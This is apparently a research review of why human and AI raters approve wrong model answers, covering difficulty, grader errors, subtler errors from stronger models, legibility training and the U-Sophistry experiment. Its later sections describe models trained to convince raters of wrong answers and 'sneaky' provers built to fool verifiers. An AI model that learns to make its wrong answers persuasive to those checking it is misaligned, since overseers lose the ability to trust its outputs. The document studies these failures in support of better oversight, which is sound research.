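To make both models fail half the time, an evaluator would therefore have had to give Opus 4.5 tasks about two and a half times as long. But METR's figures measure what models can do on tasks it selects, and people may still bring a much more capable model the same short questions. METR can also check the answers to its tasks, which isn't possible for many long tasks in ordinary work.

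### Wages, topics and length as measures of difficulty

Even a clear trend in wages, topics or task length would not show whether answers had become harder to check. These measures can also conflict. In the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic found that conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Pharmacists' tasks therefore look harder when judged by wage but much easier when judged by length, and neither measure shows whether the person asking could recognise a wrong answer about a drug.

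A task's topic is also a poor guide to how hard its answer is to check. Automated tests can check much of a program in seconds, but a reviewer may need hours to find a security flaw that no test covers. Both tasks count as coding, so a larger share of coding tasks could make answers easier or harder to check on average. How long a task takes can also mislead, because a website may take a day to build, but its owner can see at once whether a page loads.

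Some of the shift on Claude.ai probably made answers easier to check, since anyone can look up a sports result. For the longer and more valuable tasks in Claude Code, the effect depends on how often people approve wrong answers, which neither the price of the work nor its complexity score measures.

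## Whether raters check harder problems less reliably

There is fairly good evidence that non-experts and weaker AI models miss many errors when checking answers to hard problems. The evidence about experts is thinner, and the pattern doesn't hold for every task, because some hard problems have answers that are easy to check. Whether raters check harder problems less reliably matters most when a newer release is correct at least as often as its predecessor, because a drop in correctness can't explain a wider gap between approval and correctness in that case.

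Answer keys and automatic graders also become less reliable on hard problems, so some apparent false approvals are correct answers that the key or grader marked wrong.

### Non-experts judging model answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test on people. It covers 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, with ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, a family from the open BigScience project. All 32 answered questions from the same five sets, producing about 4.2 million answers.

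| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a set distance of another | How obscure the starting city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human assessments of difficulty |
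| Transformations | Reorganise or reformat information | Length of the text and amount of editing |

A survey then put all five tasks on one scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, while adding two numbers of 20 digits or more scored 99. The scale measures how hard a problem is to solve, so it doesn't directly show how hard an answer is to check.

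In a second survey, participants judged whether a model's output was correct, incorrect or an avoidance of the question, or said they were unsure. Most were non-experts, recruited online and paid £9 an hour. Zhou and colleagues found very few levels of difficulty at which participants rarely mistook a wrong answer for a correct one. These were limited to easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Checking that "quoting" solves the anagram "ngiotuq" only requires comparing the letters, whereas checking a long sum means redoing most of it.

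Models made more errors as difficulty rose, but participants did not reject more answers. Suppose raters reject 20 of every 100 answers and approve the rest. If 30 of the easy answers are wrong, raters approve at least 10 of them. If 70 of the hard answers are wrong, they approve at least 50. The minimum share of wrong answers approved therefore rises from 33% to 71%. The real increase may have been smaller, because some participants may have answered "unsure" instead of approving. The article plots the survey results as curves without stating percentages, so it is stronger evidence that people overlook errors on hard questions than it is for any estimate of how often.

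The study also found that early GPT-3 models often produced text that didn't address the question. This avoidance had almost disappeared by GPT-4, but wrong answers replaced much of it. Zhou and colleagues also compared nine LLaMA and BLOOM models with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions, in some cases with human feedback. The versions with further training avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers.

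As in the earlier example of declined questions, this change can widen the gap even if the questions and the raters' error rates stay the same. An analyst who saw more false approvals on hard questions could easily attribute them to the questions instead of the training.

The models in this study are now old, and none used external tools or the long reasoning of later systems, but the raters' difficulties are more likely to have persisted. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compares people with an AI model on 1,886 items that test knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. The model was wrong on 31.1% of the items, but the model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of all items. People working alone would therefore also have been wrong on about seven in ten of the items the model got wrong.

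When the model had low confidence, people were right 28.4% of the time on their own and 38.3% of the time when they saw its two most likely answers. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions and seldom by overriding wrong ones. The model's confidence is only a rough guide to difficulty, and people can sometimes reject an answer without knowing the right one. Still, raters who can't solve a problem can't compare an answer with their own solution, which is one of the simplest ways to notice a mistake.

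### Experts with more time and better tools

Experts make fewer of these mistakes on some tasks, especially when they can test an answer directly. The clearest contrast is in the data collected for *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) to study how well people and models detect faulty reasoning.

For the programming part, two programmers independently judged each of about 650 short programs. Half contained a subtle bug that GPT-4 had introduced and then failed to detect. To call a program incorrect, the programmers had to provide an input on which it failed. They disagreed with each other, or jointly disagreed with the original label, on only 32 programs. People who could write test cases thus found nearly all of the bugs that GPT-4 had missed.

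The medical part gave a very different result. It contained 319 multiple-choice questions, chosen so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them incorrectly according to the answer key. A medical resident answered all of them, and nine other clinicians, mostly British general practitioners, split the same questions among themselves. They could search online and saw GPT-4's full reasoning, but not the key. They spent a median of 29 minutes per question.

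The resident chose the same answer as GPT-4 on about 63% of the questions, and the other clinicians did so on about 54%. Since the key marked only 64 of GPT-4's answers as correct, the resident must have agreed with at least 137 (54%) of its 255 wrong answers. The other clinicians must have agreed with at least 42% of them.

These rates are much higher than a developer should expect on ordinary medical questions. Recchia and colleagues selected mostly questions that GPT-4 got wrong, which also picks out questions with faulty answer keys. On 97 questions neither clinician agreed with the key, perhaps because it was wrong or because it assumed American rather than British practice. But even if the key was wrong on all 97, the resident still agreed with wrong answers at least 40 times.

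The raters' expectations may also have affected their judgments. For the last 170 questions, the clinicians knew that the model did badly on this set. The resident agreed with GPT-4 69% of the time before this warning and 58% after it, while the other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. If raters trust a newer release more because of its reputation, they may approve more of its errors even when the problems are no harder.

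Two experts can also find different faults in the same text. When two reviewers checked each argument about surgery sentence by sentence, at least one objected to 1,077 sentences, but the other accepted 479 of those (44%). For arguments about grammar in Lojban, an artificial language with formal rules, the share was 22%. Some objections may have been mistaken, so these figures measure disagreement, not missed errors. Still, they suggest that one expert's approval is weaker evidence in surgery than in a field with explicit rules.

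The main finding about people checking advanced mathematics is that a reliable check takes a long time. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of which called for a proof or another open-ended answer. The team employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Even with official solutions to consult, the annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review it, and the longest took up to four hours.

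Pandit and colleagues didn't measure how often these experts would have approved wrong proofs if given less time, or whether they missed more errors on the hardest problems. Hurried experts may well check harder problems less reliably, but neither this study nor *FindTheFlaws* compares how the same experts perform on easy and hard problems.

### The hard–easy effect

Psychologists have long reported a similar pattern, called the hard–easy effect, in people's confidence in their own answers. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This seems to support the idea that raters are overconfident on hard problems, but much of the effect may come from how researchers measure it.

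Researchers usually calculate overconfidence by subtracting the share of correct answers from average confidence, and they also use that share to decide which questions are hard. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson argued in *Psychological Review* in 2000 that if people do worse on a set of questions by chance, those questions will look harder and the people will look more overconfident.

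The ends of the confidence scale create another distortion. On a question with two options, confidence runs from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. Random error can only raise a rating that should be 50% and can only lower one that should be 100%. Respondents will therefore seem overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, even if their judgement has no bias. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of general knowledge and found that the hard–easy effect nearly disappeared once they controlled for both distortions. They also found that overconfidence depended on whether researchers had selected the questions or drawn a representative sample, a difference that difficulty alone did not explain.

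The approval–correctness gap has the same weakness, since it widens as correctness falls even when raters' error rates stay the same. A test of whether raters check hard problems less reliably should therefore compare false approval rates instead of gaps, and it should measure difficulty independently of the answers being rated. Zhou and colleagues did this by using people's expectations of difficulty. The medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* lack such an independent measure because GPT-4's own errors determined which questions were included.

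Raters' false approval rate may rise with difficulty because they guess when they can't follow an answer, even if they aren't overconfident and the answers haven't persuaded them. By guessing, they would approve about half of the wrong answers they can't follow. If they catch nearly every error on easy problems, their false approval rate will rise towards 50% as more problems go beyond their understanding.

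### AI models as raters

Many developers use AI models in place of human raters, and *Hard2Verify* shows how much the choice of model matters. Pandit and colleagues asked 29 models to judge the solutions one step at a time. The experts had marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps as correct and the rest as wrong. A solution passes only if the rater accepts every step, and the published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions (21%) were fully correct. The last column of the table below compares each model's approvals with that figure.

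| Model acting as rater | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Gap on whole solutions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 32.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% | 65.5 |

The weaker raters failed by accepting nearly everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input, and a mid-sized open model from ByteDance accepted the step. Any step that relied on an earlier error also counted as wrong, so a rater that missed one error could go on to approve several wrong steps.

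These figures compare raters on only one set of hard problems. To see what happens as difficulty changes, Pandit and colleagues compared results with ProcessBench, an older test that mixes school and competition mathematics. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds the first error in flawed solutions and recognises flawless ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised checking model, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

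Harder problems probably caused part of this decline, but the comparison can't isolate their effect because the solutions in Hard2Verify also came from stronger models and more of the questions were open-ended. The score also combines accepting wrong answers, which raises approval relative to correctness, with rejecting correct ones, which lowers it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that difficulty mainly makes model verifiers reject correct answers.

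Extra reasoning improved the judgements. On judging individual steps, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements did hardly better than a single one. A developer whose automatic rater misses errors in long proofs may therefore gain more from letting it reason longer than from adding quick votes. All of these raters date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer mistakes on the same proofs.

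The evidence from programming is mixed. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether proposed solutions to 200 problems from the programming competition site AtCoder were correct. Its accuracy on solutions written by people fell steadily as the problems became harder, but its accuracy on its own solutions rose again for the hardest problems. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, showed a smaller rise.

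Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can still recognise its mistakes on problems it usually fails to solve. But a judge's accuracy can rise just because more of the answers are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of correct programs and rejects 80% of wrong ones. It is accurate 70% of the time when half of the programs are correct, and 79% of the time when only 5% are. In both cases it approves 20% of the wrong programs. A developer therefore needs separate rates for false approvals and false rejections, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a harder mix of tasks would produce more false approvals.

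### Errors in the verified answers

The false approval rate can be only as accurate as the check that decides which answers are wrong. Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems, came with an automatic grader called Omni-Judge, which compares a model's final answer with a reference answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) audited both the problems and the grader in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*. They edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that were unsuitable for this kind of grading, for example because they asked for a proof or depended on a missing image.

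Omni-Judge and a newer model, GPT-5 mini, then both graded the answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. They disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. Excluding cases where the problem or reference answer was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. In one case it failed to recognise an unsimplified fraction. The two graders agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, so the 96.4% figure is not Omni-Judge's error rate across all of them.

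Omni-Judge's mistakes largely cancelled out for GPT-5, which scored 84.5% with GPT-5 mini as the grader and 83.5% with Omni-Judge. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89.9% to 83.4% with the same change of grader. If raters had approved 92% of both models' answers, that change would have widened the gap between approval and measured correctness by 6.5 points for Gemini and about 1 point for GPT-5. A comparison between releases could go wrong in the same way if the newer model wrote its answers in a way the grader often misjudged.

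Replacing the grader doesn't correct errors in the reference answers. The mathematicians found 11 wrong or incomplete references among the 100 disagreements. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference listed four pairs, but m = 9 and n = 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to trust the reference. If an expert rater had correctly approved GPT-5's answer, the analysis would have counted that as a false approval.

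If a share c of answers is truly correct, and the check wrongly marks a share e of those as incorrect, measured correctness falls by c × e. Approval doesn't change, so the measured gap between approval and correctness is too high by the same amount. Wrong answers that the check marks as correct lower the measured gap.

Errors in the correctness check can distort the false approval rate more. In the following example, raters approve 40% of truly wrong answers and 90% of truly correct ones for both releases. The check's only mistake is to mark 5% of correct answers as wrong, and raters approve those answers at the same 90% rate as other correct ones.

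| Per 100 answers | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 70 | 95 |
| Correct but marked wrong by the check | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| True false approval rate | 40% | 40% |
| Measured false approval rate | 45% | 64% |
| True gap (points) | 5.0 | −7.5 |
| Measured gap (points) | 8.5 | −2.8 |

The newer release has only become more accurate, but raters appear to approve a much larger share of its wrong answers. It makes so few real mistakes that nearly half of the answers marked wrong are correct, and raters rightly approve most of those. An analyst can detect this by having experts re-examine a sample of the apparent false approvals from each release.

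Errors in the correctness check can also make raters look worse on hard problems than they are. Ballon and colleagues found that the two graders' scores differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems for all five models they tested. Suppose a model gets half of both easy and hard problems right, and the check wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers on easy problems and 10% on hard ones. The measured gap between approval and correctness is then 1 percentage point too high on easy problems and 5 points too high on hard ones. A shift towards hard problems would widen the measured gap even if human raters judged easy and hard problems equally well.

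## Whether stronger models make subtler errors on the same problems

A newer release may have a higher false approval rate on the same problems because its errors are subtler. There is good evidence that AI raters miss more of the errors that stronger models make, even on identical problems. The evidence about human raters is much more limited, and it is unclear how much of the effect comes from capability rather than from training on human preferences.

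### Removing errors and making them subtler

As a model improves, its obvious errors tend to disappear first, so a larger share of those that remain are hard to catch.

In this invented example, all releases answer the same 200 problems. Raters approve 10% of obvious errors, 60% of subtle ones and 90% of correct answers.

| | Older release | Newer release A | Newer release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 | 160 | 110 |
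| Obvious errors | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong answers approved | 30 | 19 | 44 |
| False approval rate | 30% | 48% | 49% |
| Gap (points) | 10.0 | 1.5 | 16.5 |

Release A only removes errors. It corrects 50 of the 60 obvious errors but just 10 of the 40 subtle ones. Its false approval rate therefore rises from 30% to 48%, even though raters are as likely as before to approve each kind of error. Release B corrects 10 obvious errors and replaces another 30 with subtle ones. Its answers to those 30 problems are still wrong, but they now give a tidy argument that misses a case instead of one that contradicts itself.

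The two newer releases have almost the same false approval rate, but the gap between approval and correctness narrows for A and widens for B. Removing old errors can't widen the gap if raters' habits stay the same, because it leaves fewer wrong answers to approve and more correct ones to reject. So if the gap widens on identical problems with unchanged raters, the newer release must also be giving wrong answers that raters find more acceptable than the older release's wrong answers to those problems, or correct answers that they reject less often.

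### Fifteen models checking one another

The most thorough test of error subtlety used only AI models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families solve 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, then judge one another's answers without an answer key. The problems covered mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning about short texts.

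Each model answered each problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty was the average success rate of all 15 models, so it didn't depend on which model's answers were being judged. Every model then judged up to eight of each model's answers to each problem, half of them correct where possible.

As problems became harder, the models accepted fewer correct answers, but there was no clear trend in how many wrong answers they rejected. This seems to be because a model often checks an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random one back. The probability that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, but GPT-4o rejected this answer because it had calculated 1/5. For 39.1% of the correct answers that were rejected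 on hard problems, the model's own solution contained a mistake of this kind.

For raters like these, a harder mix of tasks could widen the gap by lowering correctness, but not by raising the false approval rate. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their thinking modes, which reason at length before giving a verdict and caught fewer errors on harder problems. Developers increasingly use reasoning models as judges, so these exceptions may reflect current practice better than the main result does.

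The strength of the model that wrote the answer had a much larger effect on how wrong answers were judged. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all of the judges showed a similar increase in all three subject areas, and so did the reasoning models.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. For each problem, they drew one wrong answer at random from each model, and they averaged the results of eight such draws. Each model therefore contributed the same number of wrong answers to each problem, so harder problems alone cannot explain why the stronger models' errors were harder to catch.

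Matching by problem has limits, because a wrong answer might be typical of a weak model but a rare lapse for a strong one. Faulty reference answers could also make the stronger models' errors look harder to catch than they are. For mathematics, the researchers had several more graders recheck answers marked wrong, but those graders relied on the same reference answers.

Judges may also miss errors that they would make themselves. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each one. All six accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models, even after adjustment for each judge's leniency and for how readily each model's errors were accepted in general. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, so the fall from 68% to 17% may partly reflect mistakes they have in common.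 Shared mistakes can't fully explain the fall, because judges from other families also missed more of the stronger models' errors.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues also examined why the errors were hard to catch, using GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. The stronger the model, the smaller the share of its wrong answers with any of these flaws. In the answers they looked at closely, strong models would miss something early, such as one of the possible cases, and then reason consistently from there. GPT-4.1-mini may have overlooked contradictions in better-written answers, so the trend could be weaker than it looks.

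Other experiments support the link between the kind of error and the chance of catching it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B different wrong answers to trivia questions. The model's ability to recognise errors, on a scale where 0 means it can't tell right from wrong, was 5.08 for unrelated answers, 3.07 for easy ones and 2.57 for the most plausible ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models had the most trouble detecting omissions. Unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, an omission isn't in the text, so a reader can notice it only by thinking of what should have been there. If stronger models' errors shift from contradictions to missed cases, people will probably catch fewer of them.

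No people took part in *Variation in Verification*, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for human raters. For AI raters, the effect could be large enough to widen the gap even as correctness improves. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and has the false approval rates measured for Qwen2.5-72B. If the weaker model is right 50% of the time and the stronger one is right 75% of the time on the same problems, the gap is 13.5 points for the weaker model and 17 points for the stronger one.

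Subtler errors also make it less useful to discard the answers that a checker rejects. Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B on 181 mathematics problems before GPT-4o checked the answers. Among the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the difference was 2.5 points. The larger model gained less from the check because more of its errors passed.

### Training that rewarded only correct answers

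In an experiment at OpenAI, people found a model's solutions harder to check after training that rewarded only correct answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. They rewarded one model only for the right final answer, so its reward did not depend on persuading a rater. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways. Later they became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct.

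The researchers then asked contractors to judge solutions from before training, after 3,000 training steps and after 7,000. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. They saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage, so the model's rising accuracy could not by itself change the results. They could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions from before training, but were slower and less accurate with solutions from later stages. The decline was greatest on questions that the model could not reliably solve. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors across this test and a related one.

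This is evidence that a model's answers can become harder for people to check without any reward for approval. It isn't evidence that people approved more wrong answers, because Kirchner and colleagues report only overall accuracy, even in their appendices. Suppose contractors at first accepted 80% of correct solutions and rejected 80% of wrong ones, and their accuracy then fell from 80% to 70%. They might have been:

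- approving 40% of wrong solutions instead of 20%, which would raise the gap in this balanced sample from 0 to 10 points;
- accepting only 60% of correct solutions, which would lower the gap to −10 points;
- guessing more often and making both kinds of mistake equally, which would leave the gap at 0.

The last two seem at least as likely as the first when the text is unintelligible. The instructions may also have made contractors look less accurate than they were. Contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the automatic check covered only the final answer. A contractor who rejected a solution because its reasoning was garbled would have been marked wrong if the final answer was right.

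Kirchner and colleagues designed a second kind of training, the prover-verifier game, to keep solutions easy to check. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns to predict whether they are correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, which makes it harder to fool.

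The sneaky solutions show what subtler errors look like. An early solution to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade remained after a sale discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it priced four gallons instead of three. The rest of the working followed correctly from that error.

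Contractors also became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. The sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions. If contractors saw mostly those, their falling accuracy would reflect a rise in false approvals more closely than it would for the model rewarded only for correctness. But the data come from a flawed pilot with only 10 people, who had a minute for each solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the trend.

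The same pilot included a model rewarded only for the verifier's score, whether or not its answers were right. Of the three, its training was the closest to ordinary training on human feedback, yet the contractors' accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds. This is weak evidence that such training is harmless, because the pilot had so few people and the same design flaws.

The helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for contractors to judge over the course of the game. By the end they were as easy to judge as solutions from before training, though less accurate than those of the model rewarded only for correctness. A more capable model therefore need not be harder to check, but in this experiment keeping it checkable reduced its accuracy somewhat. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid that loss by leaving the solving model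 unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. Its results suggest that this can work without reducing accuracy, but it leaves tests with people to future work.

### Whether preference training explains the effect

The strong models in *Variation in Verification* may have learned to be convincing as well as to solve problems. All 15 models had further training to follow instructions, which often includes training on human preferences. If the stronger models had more or better preference training, some of the fall from 68% to 17% may come from learned convincingness rather than capability. This objection applies less to the model that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only for correctness, because it started from a version lightly tuned on mathematical texts, but they don't report a false approval rate for it.

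*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on this objection. It follows two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through stages of training. After general training on text, each model learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), without a separate reward model.

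Three AI raters judged models' answers to questions from four benchmarks, both alone and with the models' explanations. In the results, wrong answers are grouped by whether the rater had approved or rejected them without the explanation. This helps show what the explanation adds, because some answers look wrong without one.

Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 8 to 34 percentage points but had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the raters rejected. Preference training generally lowered the share they rejected after reading the explanation. Among wrong answers that raters had rejected when they saw the answer alone, that share fell in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 6 points. Among those they had first approved, it fell in six of the eight, with the largest fall, from 72% to 60%, for Tulu on grade-school mathematics. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made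 the explanations more fluent and so removed cues to the errors.

These figures support the objection but are not conclusive. Accuracy also rose during preference training in all eight comparisons, and each version's results cover only the questions it got wrong. Some of the decline may therefore have occurred because training removed errors that were easy to spot. That explanation is weaker for OLMo on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy rose only from 26% to 27%, yet the share of initially approved errors that raters caught fell from 58% to 51%. That share returned to 58% in the final released version, however.

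The effect of preference training in these two models is also much smaller than the differences between weak and strong models. The results below are for MMLU, an easier test of the same kind. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that raters rejected after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors first approved | Errors first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3.1-8B | 63% | 32% | 84% |
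| Qwen3 | 71% | 43% | 57% |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 7% | 20% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77% | 17% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 5% | 28% |

Most of the stronger models' errors were harder to catch than Tulu's, but accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3 and Grok-4 were almost equally accurate, yet raters caught far more of Qwen3's errors. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama4-Maverick was right 90% of the time, and raters still caught about four in five of its errors. The results for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 on that test are based on very few errors, since both were right at least 98% of the time.

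Differences in the models' training (including preference training), their style of explanation, or the particular questions they failed could explain these exceptions. The most reasonable reading is that stronger models usually make errors that are harder for AI raters to catch, and that preference training probably adds to the effect. How much it adds in the largest commercial models is unknown, because the stage-by-stage evidence comes from two small open models. An experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of rewarding approval, because it compares models on the same problems before and after such training.

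Zhu and colleagues also checked their AI raters against 19 undergraduates on 40 mathematics questions. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation, so the explanations did not raise their accuracy. The test was too small to show whether people miss more errors from stronger models.

### Reasoning models and human readers

Reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and much of their training rewards correct final answers. Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest that this training could make the steps harder to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether two small models could solve a problem after reading part of a reasoning model's steps, using 84,396 chains from 12 open models. More accurate models tended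 to write steps that were less useful to the small ones, but the correlation was modest, at −0.39.

Weak models also looked for wrong reasoning in mathematics problems. On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards catching errors without raising false alarms, they reached 0.83 when errors had been inserted into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, but only 0.47 on that model's natural errors. For the less accurate DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 0.90 and 0.85. The natural errors came from problems that most of the models failed, so problem difficulty may account for some of the drop. But the contrast between the two models suggests that tests with artificial errors can overstate how well raters will catch a strong model's own mistakes.

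Reports of unreadable reasoning are weaker evidence about raters. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek-R1 and some other models mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models were more legible. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test with a different hosting service and found an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. Hosting may therefore account for much of the effect. Raters who see only the final answer would also never see the unreadable part.

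*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts reasoning as legible if the user can follow it, even when it is confused or explores incorrect paths. It grades only tasks that the model solved correctly. A model could therefore score higher on this measure while its wrong answers became harder to recognise.

How an answer is displayed can also change how many errors people notice. In a user study in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked a model's reasoning faster and more accurately in three interactive formats than as ordinary text. A clearer display introduced with a new model could therefore offset the effect of subtler errors, as could better tools for raters.

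## An experiment that rewarded approval on fixed problems, and its reanalysis

In an experiment published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wen and colleagues found that human raters approved many more of a model's wrong answers after training, even though the problems stayed the same. A later reanalysis found serious faults in how the team trained the models, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what happens in commercial models.

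Wen and colleagues call the effect U-Sophistry, or unintended sophistry. A model becomes better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right, without its developers intending it. Researchers produce intended sophistry, or I-Sophistry, on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive. The main dispute became whether the experiment shows the unintended kind.

### Two tasks and three training rewards

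The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers.

The programming task used algorithmic problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

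Both tasks used small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. Each first learned from example answers and then went through reinforcement learning with one of these rewards:

- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments about such questions.
- **Reading, general:** a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
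- **Programming:** a reward for passing the two simplest tests for the problem.

The programming reward used no human feedback, but it imitated how people check code. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward turned out to correlate with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

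For each dataset, raters judged the answers the model gave to 250 sampled questions before and after reinforcement learning. They didn't know which version had written an answer, and no rater saw the same question twice. The 35 raters for reading questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. The 10 raters for programming questions were students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests.

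Raters earned more for correct verdicts, $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task. Wen and colleagues had also dropped candidates who did badly in a training phase, especially those who simply agreed with the model. Less careful raters might have approved even more wrong answers. But a 5,000-token passage is well over 3,000 words, so hardly anyone could have read a whole one in three minutes.

### Approval rose and correctness stayed nearly flat

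Raters gave their confidence that an answer was correct in steps of 25%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. The error rate below is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, whether they approved an incorrect answer or rejected a correct one.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
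| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three comparisons. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, and the gap between approval and correctness widened by 11.2 points.

The gap is the rate of wrong approvals minus the rate of wrong rejections, and the error rate is their sum, so these figures also show how each kind of mistake changed. With the general reward, the gap rose by 11.2 points and the error rate by 7.4. As a share of all answers, wrong approvals therefore rose by 9.3 points and wrong rejections fell by 1.9.

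The results differed under the task-specific reward. If correctness stayed exactly flat, wrong approvals rose by 10.8 points and wrong rejections by 4.8. The increase in wrong rejections kept the gap between approval and correctness from widening further. Raters' final error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

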